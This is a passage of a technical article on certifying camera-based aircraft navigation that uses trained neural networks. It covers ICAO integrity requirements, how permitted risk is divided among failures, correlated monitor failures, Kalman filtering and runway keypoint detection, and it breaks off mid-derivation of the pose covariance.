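# Using neural networks that cannot be fully explained in high-integrity navigation and positioning

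## What high-integrity navigation requires and why neural networks are hard to fit in

High-integrity navigation is positioning for vehicles in which a wrong position can kill people. The system estimates the vehicle's position and bounds the probability that the estimate is dangerously wrong and no one on board has been warned. Airliners descending through cloud depend on it, as do railways that want to tell from position alone which of two parallel tracks a train is on. The usual inputs are signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS, inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation, and radio beacons on the ground. Engineers now want to add cameras, along with deep neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training examples instead of following rules that a person wrote.

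Neural networks are hard to fit into aviation because assessors trust a component when its designers can show why it behaves as it does, and designers cannot show this for a trained network in the form assessors are used to.

An airliner on final approach could work out its position using a camera in its nose. In each image, a neural network finds the four corners of the runway. These corners serve as keypoints, which are points whose real-world locations are stored in a database. Geometry then gives the aircraft's pose, the six numbers that describe its position and orientation. The pilots or the autopilot follow the result down to the decision height, where the pilots must either see the runway or climb away. On a Category I approach, the least demanding kind of precision approach, the decision height is no lower than 60 m, as Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022) note in *Integrity of Visual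 Navigation*, a review of how far camera positioning can meet aviation's standards.

### Four requirements on one approach

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the common terms for judging a navigation service. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Manual* gives four criteria: accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability.

Accuracy is how close the estimated position is to the true position. If the camera system puts the aircraft 100 m above the runway and its true height is 97 m, the vertical error is 3 m. Standards usually state accuracy as the error that 95 per cent of position estimates stay within, which doesn't limit how large the errors in the other 5 per cent can be.

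Integrity concerns those others. It is the trust that a user can place in the output, and it includes the system's ability to warn when nobody should use that output. Three quantities make it precise. The alert limit is the largest position error that is safe for the operation. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between an unsafe error and the warning. The protection level is needed because nobody in flight knows the true error: the system computes, from its measurements and a model of their errors, a bound that the true error may exceed only with a stated tiny probability. When the protection level rises above the alert limit, the system raises an alert. The integrity risk is then

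integrity risk = P(position error > alert limit, and no alert within the time to alert),

and the designer must keep it below a figure that the operation sets.

Suppose the vertical alert limit is 10 m. If the protection level is 7 m and the true error is 3 m, the approach can continue safely. If the protection level is 12 m and the error is still 3 m, the system raises an alert and the crew abandon an approach they could have flown safely. If the protection level is 7 m and the true error is 8 m, the error exceeds its bound, which engineers call misleading information, but the aircraft is still within safe limits. If the true error is instead 15 m at the same protection level, the aircraft is in danger and no alert sounds. Only this last case counts toward integrity risk.

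Continuity is the probability that the service, once the approach has begun, continues without unplanned interruption. Availability is the share of time in which the accuracy, integrity and continuity requirements are all met. A camera system that cannot find the runway in fog and flags its output as unusable keeps its integrity but loses availability.

ICAO's *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2018), in the edition amended to November 2020, sets these figures for a Category I precision approach by satellite:

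| Requirement | Category I figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (95 per cent of positions) | 16 m horizontally, 6 m to 4 m vertically |
| Integrity | 1 − 2×10⁻⁷ in any approach |
| Alert limit | 40 m horizontally, 35 m to 10 m vertically |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Continuity | 1 − 8×10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds |
| Availability | 0.99 to 0.99999 |

A designer may use a vertical alert limit above 10 m only after a safety analysis of the specific system. ICAO wrote the figures for satellite signals and a fault-free receiver, so they are only a point of comparison for a camera. An integrity risk of 2×10⁻⁷ means one integrity failure in five million approaches, and an airport with a thousand landings a day would take almost fourteen years to handle that many approaches.

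Good accuracy alone does not ensure this. If vertical errors follow the bell curve exactly and 95 per cent of them are within 4 m, the standard deviation is about 2 m. The 10 m alert limit is then 4.9 standard deviations from zero, and the chance of exceeding it at any one moment is about one in a million. That is already about five times the allowance for the entire approach, so even this system would need a monitor to catch its worst errors. Zhu and colleagues point out in *Integrity of Visual Navigation* that real errors have longer tails than the bell curve.

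Six seconds is also a long time near the ground. An airliner descending the usual three-degree slope at 70 m per second travels 420 m in that time and loses about 22 m of height, more than a third of its height at the decision point.

Raising more alerts can improve integrity but reduces continuity. The permitted continuity loss of 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds amounts to roughly one interrupted approach in 12,500, if the final approach lasts two and a half minutes. A system that raised an alert at every doubtful image would have excellent integrity but interrupt too many approaches to be useful. An interruption is less serious than an unsafe position without a warning, which can end in a crash. ICAO treats a missed approach at this category as a normal operation, so its manual classes an interruption as a matter of efficiency.

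For autonomous driving, Zhu and colleagues give, as orders of magnitude, an integrity risk of 10⁻⁶ and an alert limit of 2.5 m. For a train changing track, they give 10⁻⁸ with the same alert limit. The car is allowed a higher integrity risk than the airliner, but its alert limit is far smaller.

### How a conventional component earns trust

The routine that turns runway corners into a pose is conventional software, and its designers start from written requirements. One requirement might be that the routine shall declare the position invalid if it has fewer than four corners. A programmer writes code to implement this, and a second engineer reviews the code against the requirement. Testers also work from the requirement, running the routine with three corners, four corners and none. Records link each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. If a requirement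 has no code, the implementation is incomplete, and any code that no requirement calls for must be justified or removed.

None of this proves that the software is free of mistakes. The requirement itself may be wrong, because four corners that lie almost in a line would satisfy it and still give a poor position. But an assessor can read the requirement and point out the flaw. Because the rule is visible, a few tests can also cover many cases. Once the assessor has read the line that counts corners, a test with three corners represents every case with three corners, on any runway in any weather, because the code treats all those cases the same way.

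### What a neural network is, and in what sense it is opaque

A deep neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its input here is the image, a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies the values in each small patch of the grid by numbers called weights, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The next layer does the same to the results of the first. After dozens of layers the last one produces eight numbers, the two image coordinates of each corner. In symbols, a typical layer computes

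y = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W the table of weights, b the constants and y the list going out. The last layer usually omits the replacement with zero. In the layers before it that step is essential, since without it the whole stack would collapse into a single weighted sum and could represent only very simple relations. Networks for images commonly have millions of weights.

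Nobody picks these weights by hand. They start as random numbers. Engineers collect images for which they know the true positions of the corners, run them through the network, and measure the miss with a quantity called the loss, for example the sum of the squared distances in pixels between predicted and true corners. Calculus gives the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight w, and the training program moves every weight a small step downhill:

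w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

with η the size of the step. After a great many repetitions the misses on the training images become small. The engineers then freeze the weights, and the aircraft would carry the frozen network.

The training procedure only adjusts the weights to lower the loss. It contains no rules about paint, perspective or runways. If most of the training pictures happened to include a road just short of the runway, weights that respond to the road could lower the loss as much as weights that respond to the runway's edge, and the engineers could not tell from the score on those pictures which kind they had.

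An opaque network is a trained neural network whose weights anyone with the file can read but whose outputs nobody can trace to reviewed design rules. The term does not imply secrecy or randomness. Engineers can copy the weights and protect them with a checksum. Inference, which means running the trained network on a new image, can be deterministic. With a fixed processor and a fixed order of operations, the same image gives the same eight numbers every time.

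Airbus (2026), describing its research on AI for future cockpits, requires its engineers to "maintain absolute visibility over all software lines of code". A neural network can meet that demand, because the code that runs it is little more than loops of multiplication and addition, which a reviewer can trace to requirements. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which no programmer wrote. The complete explanation of why the network put the left corner at column 412 of the image and not at column 430 is a list of multiplications, possibly billions of them, since the network applies the same weights repeatedly across the picture. No requirement exists for any single weight, so a reviewer has no basis for calling one right or wrong. One test also doesn't stand for a family of cases, as it did with the corner count, because a second image that looks the same to a person may differ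 in a way that affects the network's output.

A fair objection is that engineers could treat the network as one more noisy sensor. Navigation has always relied on things that no design rule explains. For example, the upper atmosphere delays satellite signals, and engineers measure, model and bound that delay.

This is a sound starting point, but it is hard to apply to neural networks because their errors change in ways that are difficult to predict. According to the ICAO manual, ground beacons have fairly repeatable errors, so engineers can measure them in a short inspection flight and assume that the result still holds afterwards. Satellite errors shift over hours, mainly with satellite geometry and the state of the atmosphere, which engineers understand and can model. A network's errors change with the content of the image, and no physical theory predicts how much fresh snow, a long shadow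 or a newly painted taxiway will affect them, if at all. Zhu and colleagues found the output integrity of deep networks so difficult to validate in practice that they excluded networks that estimate pose directly from an image from their proposed framework. They kept methods that first pick out points and then apply geometry, including those that use learned point detectors. The network in the running example is a detector of this kind, so its errors are easier to examine, although the network itself is no easier to explain.

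### Why engineers want networks anyway

Satellite navigation has become less dependable because of jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals with a transmitter on the same frequencies. Spoofing broadcasts counterfeit signals that make the receiver compute a false position. Jamming mostly reduces continuity and availability, because the receiver stops working and the crew notice. Spoofing compromises integrity, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, warns in *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that false positions sometimes appear without any cockpit warning.

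The same assessment counts GPS signal losses in data that aircraft recorded in flight. The rate doubled from 28.1 per thousand flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then roughly levelled off at a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Receivers can also be slow to recover. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found a significant number of cases in which recovery took more than 30 minutes, long enough for interference during cruise to disrupt the approach. Incident reports have grown faster than recorded losses. According to IATA figures cited by Creamer Media (2026), airlines reported 67 per cent more jamming incidents and 193 per cent more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023. Airlines share these reports voluntarily, so part of the growth may come from more diligent reporting.

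Interference also occurs away from war zones. *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026), a paper that IATA and the Latin American airlines' association submitted to an ICAO meeting, describes a significant increase in signal loss since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean. On 9 November 2026, interference affected the Netherlands and its neighbours for about twenty minutes. Estimates of the number of aircraft affected range from around fifty (IO+, *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands*, 2026) to about eighty (UA.News, *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft*, 2026). Seven flights bound for Amsterdam reported problems, but all landed safely. Dutch air traffic control thought jamming was the likely cause.

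The Dutch case supports having a second source of position, but it does not yet show that the source should be a camera, let alone a neural network. If the runway has an instrument landing system (ILS), which sends radio beams up the approach path from the ground, a crew that loses GPS can use that. Many smaller airfields have no ILS, and a camera on the aircraft is attractive there because it can use the runway itself as the landing aid.

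Camera-based navigation uses neural networks because hand-written rules interpret images poorly. A programmer can write rules that identify a runway by two long bright edges meeting near the horizon. These rules work on a clear day but fail on wet asphalt, on worn paint, in low sun, or where a taxiway runs parallel to the runway. Each failure requires another rule, and soon there are more exceptions than the programmer can handle. A network trained on example images generally does much better on varied pictures, but the engineer no longer has a list of reasons why it works.

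In June 2026 Airbus presented its Vision Landing Application, which uses AI to analyse runway features in real time from onboard cameras. It is meant to provide an additional, independent source of position that could guide the pilots or the aircraft, and could allow automatic landing at airports without advanced ground equipment or out of reach of satellite signals. The work began in 2018 with a project called ATTOL. *Multiple Approach Flight Imagery & Data to Automate Commercial Aircraft Landings*, a page from the Airbus research unit Acubed, claims that ATTOL achieved the first fully automatic vision-based taxi, take-off and landing of a commercial aircraft in 2020. Later projects addressed bad weather, approaches that line up with the runway late, and unequipped airfields. The current project, Optimate, started with an A350 cockpit mounted on a road vehicle and is due to end with an automated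 gate-to-gate mission on an A350 test aircraft.

Airbus describes the vision system as research and "far from commercial certification". The announcement gives no error statistics, alert limit or integrity risk. A successful landing on camera guidance shows that the system can be accurate enough on one occasion, but by the arithmetic above it is almost no evidence about a risk of one in five million approaches. The word "independent" also needs qualifying, because an Airbus research leader told Imaging and Machine Vision Europe that the demonstrators combine cameras with laser sensors and satellite positioning. A combined position is independent of the satellites only if a spoofed signal cannot shift it.

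An assessor who reviews a navigation system containing a neural network can read every weight in the network and will find no rule behind any of its outputs. The assessor should instead ask what the applicant can show about the whole system when nobody can explain the network.

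## Deciding how much safety may depend on the network

Before choosing cameras or collecting training images, the engineer has to decide how much harm a wrong output could do, because the potential harm determines how much evidence the assessor will need. The engineer lists the ways the network can fail, traces each to its effect on the vehicle, and divides the permitted risk among these failures.

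### How the network fails and what happens to the aircraft

The mildest failure is no output. If fog hides the runway, water covers the lens or the processor stops, the pose routine receives no corners. If nothing else can guide the aircraft, the crew climb away, which is a loss of continuity but not of integrity.

Noisy output is harder to classify. In haze, or when the runway is still small in the image, the corners scatter around their true positions and the computed position fluctuates. If the network also outputs a larger uncertainty, the protection level rises to match, but if that uncertainty stays small, the protection level is too low and the noise threatens integrity.

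The dangerous failure is a wrong output with a small stated uncertainty. Suppose the network places all four runway corners on a taxiway 180 m to the side. The geometry produces a plausible pose, the protection level stays at a few metres, and the autopilot lines up with the taxiway. The equivalent error for a train is a position on the neighbouring track. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that networks can be wrong with high confidence, so engineers cannot use the raw output scores to detect failures. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University and Airbus paper on this kind of runway system, lists mislabelled corners, misidentified runway edges and lighting artefacts as likely causes of such failures.

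### Dividing the permitted risk

The permitted integrity risk is one number for the whole operation, and every failure that could lead to an unsafe position uses up part of it:

Σ P(failure) × P(unsafe error and no alert | failure) ≤ permitted integrity risk.

The sum includes the case in which nothing has failed but ordinary noise is large. For a confident wrong output, the first factor is the fault rate. If the engineer assumes that every such output is hazardous, the second factor is the probability of missed detection.

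The permitted failure rates come from the accident rate that aviation tolerates. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, a study by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues from the French civil aviation university ENAC and the equipment maker Safran, starts from one destroyed aircraft in 10⁸ approaches. It assumes ten incidents for every accident, which gives 10⁻⁷ per approach, and splits this equally between lost guidance and misleading guidance. It then adjusts both rates for the crew's ability to recover. Pilots who lose guidance in the last seconds can often continue by eye, so the permitted rate of lost guidance rises by a factor of 2,000, to 10⁻⁴. Misleading guidance can deceive the pilots too, so its permitted rate rises by a factor of only seven, to 3.5×10⁻⁷. The study allots 2×10⁻⁷ of that to errors from outside the equipment, which the navigation system's own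 monitoring must catch.

The next step is to divide the number among the failures, and here the engineer has little to go on. Bruvik and colleagues give half to ordinary noise and half to faults, because keypoint faults have no record like the years of monitoring behind satellite fault rates. In their simulated case the total is 10⁻⁵ and each of the four corners is wrong with probability 10⁻⁴. Some single corner is then wrong with probability 4×10⁻⁴, and the monitor may miss

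5×10⁻⁶ ÷ 4×10⁻⁴ = 0.0125,

or one fault in 80. With the Category I figure of 2×10⁻⁷ in place of 10⁻⁵, it may miss only one in 4,000.

Both answers depend on the assumed rate of 10⁻⁴. If the true rate were 10⁻³, the risk with the same monitor would be ten times the permitted level. The calculation also assumes that the corners fail independently, in which case two or more would be wrong together about six times in 10⁸, which is negligible beside 10⁻⁵. But on the taxiway all four corners are wrong for the same reason, and with only four corners the geometric check cannot be relied on to detect more than one wrong corner.

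All the rates must refer to the same period. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 1,500 during a 150-second approach, so an error rate per image is of little use until the engineer knows how long errors last. A shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause errors in the next hundred. Thys and colleagues assume that a vision failure lasts for the whole approach, and count faults per approach.

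### Four roles for the same network

What the aircraft does with the output changes the effect of each failure.

| Role | No output | Confident wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a pilot | The pilot flies on other instruments | The pilot may follow it |
| Continuity when satellites fail | The approach ends if the satellites are out too | The aircraft leaves its path during the outage |
| Cross-check on another sensor | The other sensor goes unchecked | Usually a false alarm; rarely, agreement with a faulty sensor |
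| Sole source of position | Guidance ends | The aircraft leaves its path |

Pilots can ignore a network that only gives advice, but the crew factor of seven suggests that they are a weak defence against guidance that looks normal. An Aviation Today article (2021) on European work towards approving such software quotes a warning that advisory uses like visual landing guidance "carry actual safety risks". An advisory network therefore still needs a bounded rate of confident errors, unless the pilot has a trustworthy instrument to check it against and time to do so.

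In the continuity role, the camera takes over when other guidance is lost. *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* proposes this for failures of either the instrument landing system or satellite navigation. An assessor should not accept credit for the rarity of outages, because interference is not spread evenly, and at an airport next to a jammer the network might guide every approach. With that credit, if satellite navigation fails on one approach in 1,000 and the network errs on one in 1,000, the two would coincide once in a million approaches, and a monitor that misses one error in ten would seem good enough for a limit of 10⁻⁷. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023), on landing small aircraft in cities, has the safer rule that the aircraft uses vision for navigation only if the vision system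 meets the integrity requirement by itself.

A camera used as a cross-check monitors the position from another sensor and supplies no guidance itself. *Vision-aided integrity monitor for precision relative navigation systems* (Calhoun, Raquet and Peterson, 2015) proposes such a monitor for GPS-based positioning in tasks like aerial refuelling and precision landing, and Hecker's *Optical Aircraft Positioning for Monitoring of the Integrated Navigation System* covers the same idea for the landing approach. The position is unsafe only if the other sensor fails and the camera check misses the failure, which sharply reduces the demand on the network's integrity but raises the demand on its continuity. A network that errs on one approach in 1,000 and can veto the satellite position would interrupt about twelve times as many approaches as the Category I figure allows.

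A sole source has to meet every requirement by itself. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system close to this role in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Neural networks use cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance and heading relative to the runway centre line after touchdown, and the autopilot steers by these estimates. A human can override the system in only one of the two scenarios they consider. For research purposes, they assign the system level A, the most rigorous design assurance level.

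The cross-check is the easiest role to defend for a first use of an opaque network, provided that a disagreement leads to a further check before the crew abandon the approach. The continuity role offers more benefit and is the one the ENAC study develops in detail.

### Why the ENAC study keeps two navigation solutions

Thys and colleagues consider a Category I approach by an aircraft with a satellite receiver, a high-grade inertial unit, a barometric altimeter and one or more cameras. The receiver uses a satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS), which broadcasts corrections and warnings. An image processor finds landmarks on the runway and matches them to published coordinates, so each landmark fixes a line of sight from the camera. The study describes the image processing in general terms, and in the running example a neural network performs it.

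The obvious design feeds all the measurements into one Kalman filter, a routine that predicts the aircraft's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter keeps working if either the satellites or the camera drop out, which improves continuity. But a camera fault can now corrupt the position even when the satellites are working correctly, so camera faults need a share of the allowed risk of 2×10⁻⁷. This leaves less for satellite faults, so adding a camera makes the requirement on the satellite signals stricter. *IM-GIV* (2024), which fuses satellite, inertial and camera measurements in a single estimate, distinguishes eight fault modes and divides the horizontal integrity risk equally among the six that need an allocation.

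The ENAC design therefore runs two solutions in parallel, Main Navigation and Vision Navigation. Both use the inertial unit and the altimeter, but only Main Navigation uses the satellites and only Vision Navigation uses the camera. The aircraft follows Main Navigation until the system declares the satellite service lost, then Vision Navigation. Since only one guides the aircraft at a time, and nobody can predict which, each gets the full 2×10⁻⁷. Main Navigation keeps the allocation between noise and satellite faults that earlier work established.

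Adding a camera greatly relaxes the continuity requirement on the satellite signals. Losses from outside the equipment are allowed to interrupt 8×10⁻⁵ of approaches. Without a camera, the satellite signals must meet that limit alone. With a camera, an approach is interrupted only if both sources are lost. Thys and colleagues assume that weather blinds the camera on 5 per cent of approaches, and they allow another 3 per cent for false alarms from the vision monitor, so the camera is unavailable on 8 per cent of approaches. The satellite signals may then fail on one approach in 1,000 (0.08 × 10⁻³ = 8×10⁻⁵), which is 12.5 times as often as without a camera. The camera equipment itself may fail on one approach in ten.

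Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if bad weather and satellite outages are unrelated, which is a reasonable assumption for fog and jamming. The one-in-20 figure is more doubtful because it is an average. At an airport with winter fog, the camera can be unusable for days, when crews most need instrument guidance.

For integrity, Thys and colleagues distinguish two new failures. The image processor may pick a landmark that does not belong to the intended runway, or it may match a genuine landmark to the wrong coordinates. Either produces a bias that the monitor must catch. They count glare, blur and haze as noise, which they allot 4×10⁻⁸ of the 2×10⁻⁷ total. The printed share for failures is 1.6×10⁻⁸, but the two shares add up to the total only if it is 1.6×10⁻⁷. They assume that vision fails on 1.6×10⁻⁴ of approaches, so the monitor may miss at most one failure in 1,000, or one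 in 10,000 if the printed share is correct. They chose the 1.6×10⁻⁴ fault rate to be slightly more cautious than an earlier suggestion of 10⁻⁴, and they say the true rate is difficult to establish.

The study separates equipment failures, which certification must make rare enough, from failures caused by the surroundings, which the monitor must catch. It assumes that equipment with no fault produces a correct measurement. That assumption fails when the image processor is an opaque neural network, because a processor with no fault can run the frozen weights as intended and still put the corner in the wrong place. The engineer should count such errors among those the monitor has to catch.

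The other difficulty is that a spoofed receiver may report no fault, so the system would never switch to vision. Main Navigation would then follow the false position even though Vision Navigation had a better one. Comparing the two positions would expose the difference, but it would also allow the vision system to reject Main Navigation's position, which would cause false alarms.

### When two monitors fail together

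Suppose the engineer gives the network's hazardous errors a limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach, and the network makes such an error on one approach in 1,000. Then

10⁻³ × P(missed detection) ≤ 10⁻⁷,

so the monitors together may miss at most one error in 10,000. No single monitor available is that good, but two of them miss only one in 100 each. If they fail independently, both miss the same error with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, which just meets the limit.

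Suppose that 10 per cent of each monitor's misses come from a cause that makes both miss the same error. The probability that both miss an error is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ from the shared cause, plus 0.009 × 0.009, or about 8×10⁻⁵, from the remaining misses. Together the monitors miss about one error in 1,000, ten times the allowed rate. At an airport with a thousand landings a day, the expected interval between undetected hazardous errors drops from 27 years to about two and a half. A third monitor with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would make all three miss the error.

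Even if better monitors each missed only one error in 200, the pair would meet the limit only if no more than about 1.5 per cent of their misses had a common cause.

Assuming that a monitor misses only one error in 100 is already optimistic. In experiments on vision-based landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined a monitor for operating conditions with one for unfamiliar images. Together they lowered availability by 0.275 and reduced the paper's measure of remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, which left most of the hazard in place. The combined gain from different types of monitor was close to the sum of their separate gains.

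Multiple cameras can fail from the same cause because they all look at the same scene. For example, low sun over the runway threshold affects the cameras on the nose and both wings at once. A second camera protects against independent faults like a cracked lens, but a sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, is a better addition.

Maps are a less obvious cause. If the database stores the runway as a tenth longer and wider than it is, the corners in the image perfectly fit an aircraft that is a tenth farther away and a tenth higher. At a true height of 60 m the system computes 66 m, and any monitor that uses the same database finds no error. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a real case of this kind in software that processes a satellite catalogue. Two checking paths imported the same table of constants, so no input could make their results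 differ on the codes in it. Someone found the errors by going back to the source's own documentation, and the equivalent for a runway is a new survey.

Training data does the same to learned components. If the network and a learned monitor both come from pictures without snow, snow may defeat both. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how far pairs of networks fail on the same images. For two components that each fail with a small probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ,

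P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

On handwritten letters, pairs of networks that shared their training data had a correlation of 0.71. Separate training data reduced it to 0.58, while changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. The correlation was close to 1 on the images where the networks were most certain, and far lower where they were unsure. Special training could remove the correlation but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of an object helped more, though not enough to make them independent. These were small networks on simple pictures, all doing the same task, so the numbers do not apply to runway monitors. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.6 would still mean the pair missed about one error in 160.

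Separate human teams do not guarantee independence either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without contact, and their versions' failures were strongly correlated. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Shared causes of failure also matter in satellite navigation. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, requires makers of satellite-aided inertial systems who claim a probability of misleading information of 10⁻⁷ or less to consider faults that affect two or more satellites at once.

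An applicant who claims that two monitors are independent will need a lot of data to prove it. Showing that the correlation is no larger than each monitor's miss rate of 0.01 takes at least 27,000 hazardous network errors, according to a formula derived by Gottschalk and colleagues. If the network makes one such error per 1,000 approaches, that means 27 million approaches. Engineers can collect errors faster by provoking them in simulation, but the result then covers only the kinds of error they thought to provoke.

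## Choosing what the network outputs and where it enters the position estimate

After settling the camera's role, the engineer decides which numbers the network produces and where conventional software takes over. If the network outputs a finished pose, the assessor can examine only that answer. If it outputs runway corners or a correction to one satellite measurement, software with written requirements does most of the calculation, and spare measurements may expose an error.

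Most of these designs feed a Kalman filter, and some let the network adjust the filter itself, so the filter comes first.

### How a Kalman filter works

A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the vehicle's state, such as its position and velocity, in a list x. It also keeps a table P, the covariance, which records how uncertain each entry of x is and how the errors in different entries are correlated. The filter alternates between two steps.

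The predict step moves the old estimate forward in time:

x⁻ = Ax

P⁻ = APAᵀ + Q

A holds the rules of motion, such as "new position equals old position plus velocity times time". Q adds uncertainty for whatever those rules leave out, such as gusts.

The update step brings in a new measurement z, whose noise has covariance R:

K = P⁻Cᵀ(CP⁻Cᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K(z − Cx⁻)

P = (I − KC)P⁻

C turns a state into the measurement it should produce, so z − Cx⁻ is the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The gain K sets how much of that difference the filter adds to its estimate. I is the identity matrix.

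Suppose the filter predicts a height of 100 m with a variance of 4 m², and the camera measures 106 m with a variance of 12 m². The gain is 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25, so the estimate moves to 101.5 m and its variance falls to 3 m². If the camera's stated variance were 1 m², the gain would be 0.8 and the estimate 104.8 m. In this example, understating the variance makes an error in the camera's measurement shift the estimate about three times as far.

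The equations also assume that the errors of successive measurements are unrelated, but camera errors usually are related. Suppose the true height is 100 m and a shadow makes the camera read 6 m too high in ten images in a row, each with a stated variance of 12 m². The filter treats these as ten independent measurements. Ignoring motion between images, its final estimate is 104.6 m, with a stated standard deviation of just under 1 m.

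*Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) suggests dealing with correlated noise by either taking measurements further apart in time or using a version of the filter that models the correlation. On data from one real runway approach, leaving at least a second between measurements brought the correlation below a third of its maximum, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

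### Where a network can go

| Network output | What engineers can still analyse | Redundancy left | Effect of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Overall error statistics | None within the image | All six numbers may be wrong |
| Keypoints | Camera model, runway geometry, pose fit | Two spare coordinates with four corners | The pose shifts, often with a visible misfit |
| Satellite position correction | The position before correction | Little after correction | The whole position shifts |
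| Satellite range corrections | Satellite geometry, position fit | Spare satellites, unless corrections share errors | The fit shifts, often with a visible misfit |
| Satellite weights or rejection | Satellite geometry, position fit | The satellites that remain | Good signals lost or bad ones kept |
| Filter noise settings | All the filter equations | All the measurements | Too much or too little weight on a measurement |
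| Filter gain | Motion and measurement models | All the measurements, but no dependable covariance | Any measurement may get any weight |

The most opaque interface is a network that outputs a pose directly from an image. Engineers can record the network's errors and compare its pose with another sensor's. But it gives only six outputs for the six unknowns of the pose, and any six numbers describe a possible pose, so there are no redundant outputs for checking the pose within the image.

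The network also needs the runway's dimensions, because a larger runway farther away can look exactly the same as a smaller one nearby. It must either recognise the individual runway or receive the dimensions as an extra input. The dimensions belong in a database, because if the network learns them from training images, nobody can look them up or correct them after the airport rebuilds the runway. For a first system that has to meet an integrity requirement, Zhu and colleagues were right to leave this design out of their framework.

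### From image to runway corners

The keypoint route asks less of the network. It has to find the corners in the image, and conventional software does the rest.

The runway usually fills a small part of the image, so the system first cuts out a square around it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) used squares of 224 by 224 pixels from images of roughly 3,000 by 2,000. The program drew squares at random until one contained the whole runway, which works only when the corner positions are already known. An aircraft needs a separate detector to place the square, and if that detector picks a taxiway, all four corner estimates will be wrong.

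Precision also drops when the runway is too large for the square. The program halves the image's resolution until the runway fits, so after one halving, a one-pixel error in the square equals two pixels in the original image.

The network next reduces the square to a coarse grid. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* by Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), the grid has 16 by 16 cells, each covering 14 by 14 pixels, and the network represents each cell with 384 numbers. For each corner, the output stage multiplies a cell's numbers by 384 learned weights and adds the products to get that cell's activation, which should be high where the corner is.

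Choosing the cell with the highest activation would locate a corner only to the nearest cell. The soft-argmax operation gets a finer answer by averaging the cell centres. If hₚ is the activation of cell p, and (uₚ, vₚ) is its centre, then

αₚ = exp(hₚ) / Σ exp(h_q), summed over all cells q

û = Σ αₚuₚ and v̂ = Σ αₚvₚ, summed over all cells p.

The first line turns the activations into positive weights that add up to one, and the second takes the weighted average. Suppose two neighbouring cells, centred on columns 105 and 119, have activations of 2.0 and 3.1, and all other activations are far lower. The weights are about 0.25 and 0.75, which puts the corner at column 115.5. The average changes smoothly with the activations, so training can adjust the network's weights by following the slope of the loss. Training could not do this with the position of the cell with the highest activation, because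 that position jumps from one cell to the next.

The operation improved accuracy in the 2025 experiments. Valentin and colleagues attached it to three standard image networks and compared it with a conventional output stage, which mixes all the image features and loses much of their spatial layout. The average error on validation images fell from 1.46 to 0.80 pixels with the first network, from 2.50 to 0.65 with the second and from 10.59 to 0.50 with the third. These errors are measured within the cropped square, and the comparison assumes the crop is correct.

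The smoothness of soft-argmax helps training, but it also means the output can fall between two candidates. If the activations are equally high at the true corner, in column 63, and at a similar taxiway corner, in column 175, soft-argmax averages them and outputs column 119, where there may be only grass.

An assessor can check all this arithmetic by hand. The output stage in the 2026 design has only about 1,500 weights. Valentin and colleagues kept it small to limit how much hidden processing it could do. The earlier part of the network, which recognises the runway and produces the 384 numbers, remains opaque.

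### From runway corners to a pose

The solver starts with the corners' real-world positions from the database and a first guess at the pose, for instance the filter's prediction. It converts each corner into camera coordinates, with x′ pointing forward, y′ to the right and z′ up, and computes where the corner should appear:

u = f y′/x′ and v = f z′/x′,

where f is the focal length in pixels, and u and v run from the centre of the image. It compares these positions with the network's, changes the pose slightly to reduce the differences, and repeats until the differences stop shrinking. The answer is the position p and orientation θ that minimise

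Σ ‖yₖ − proj(ξₖ; p, θ)‖² / σₖ²,

where yₖ is the network's position for corner k, ξₖ the corner's surveyed position, and σₖ the uncertainty that the network states for it. Corners with a large stated uncertainty count for less.

The solver also computes J, the table of slopes that shows how far each image coordinate moves when each pose number changes. With Σ_y for the covariance of the corner errors, the covariance of the pose is approximately

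(JᵀΣ_y⁻¹J)⁻¹.

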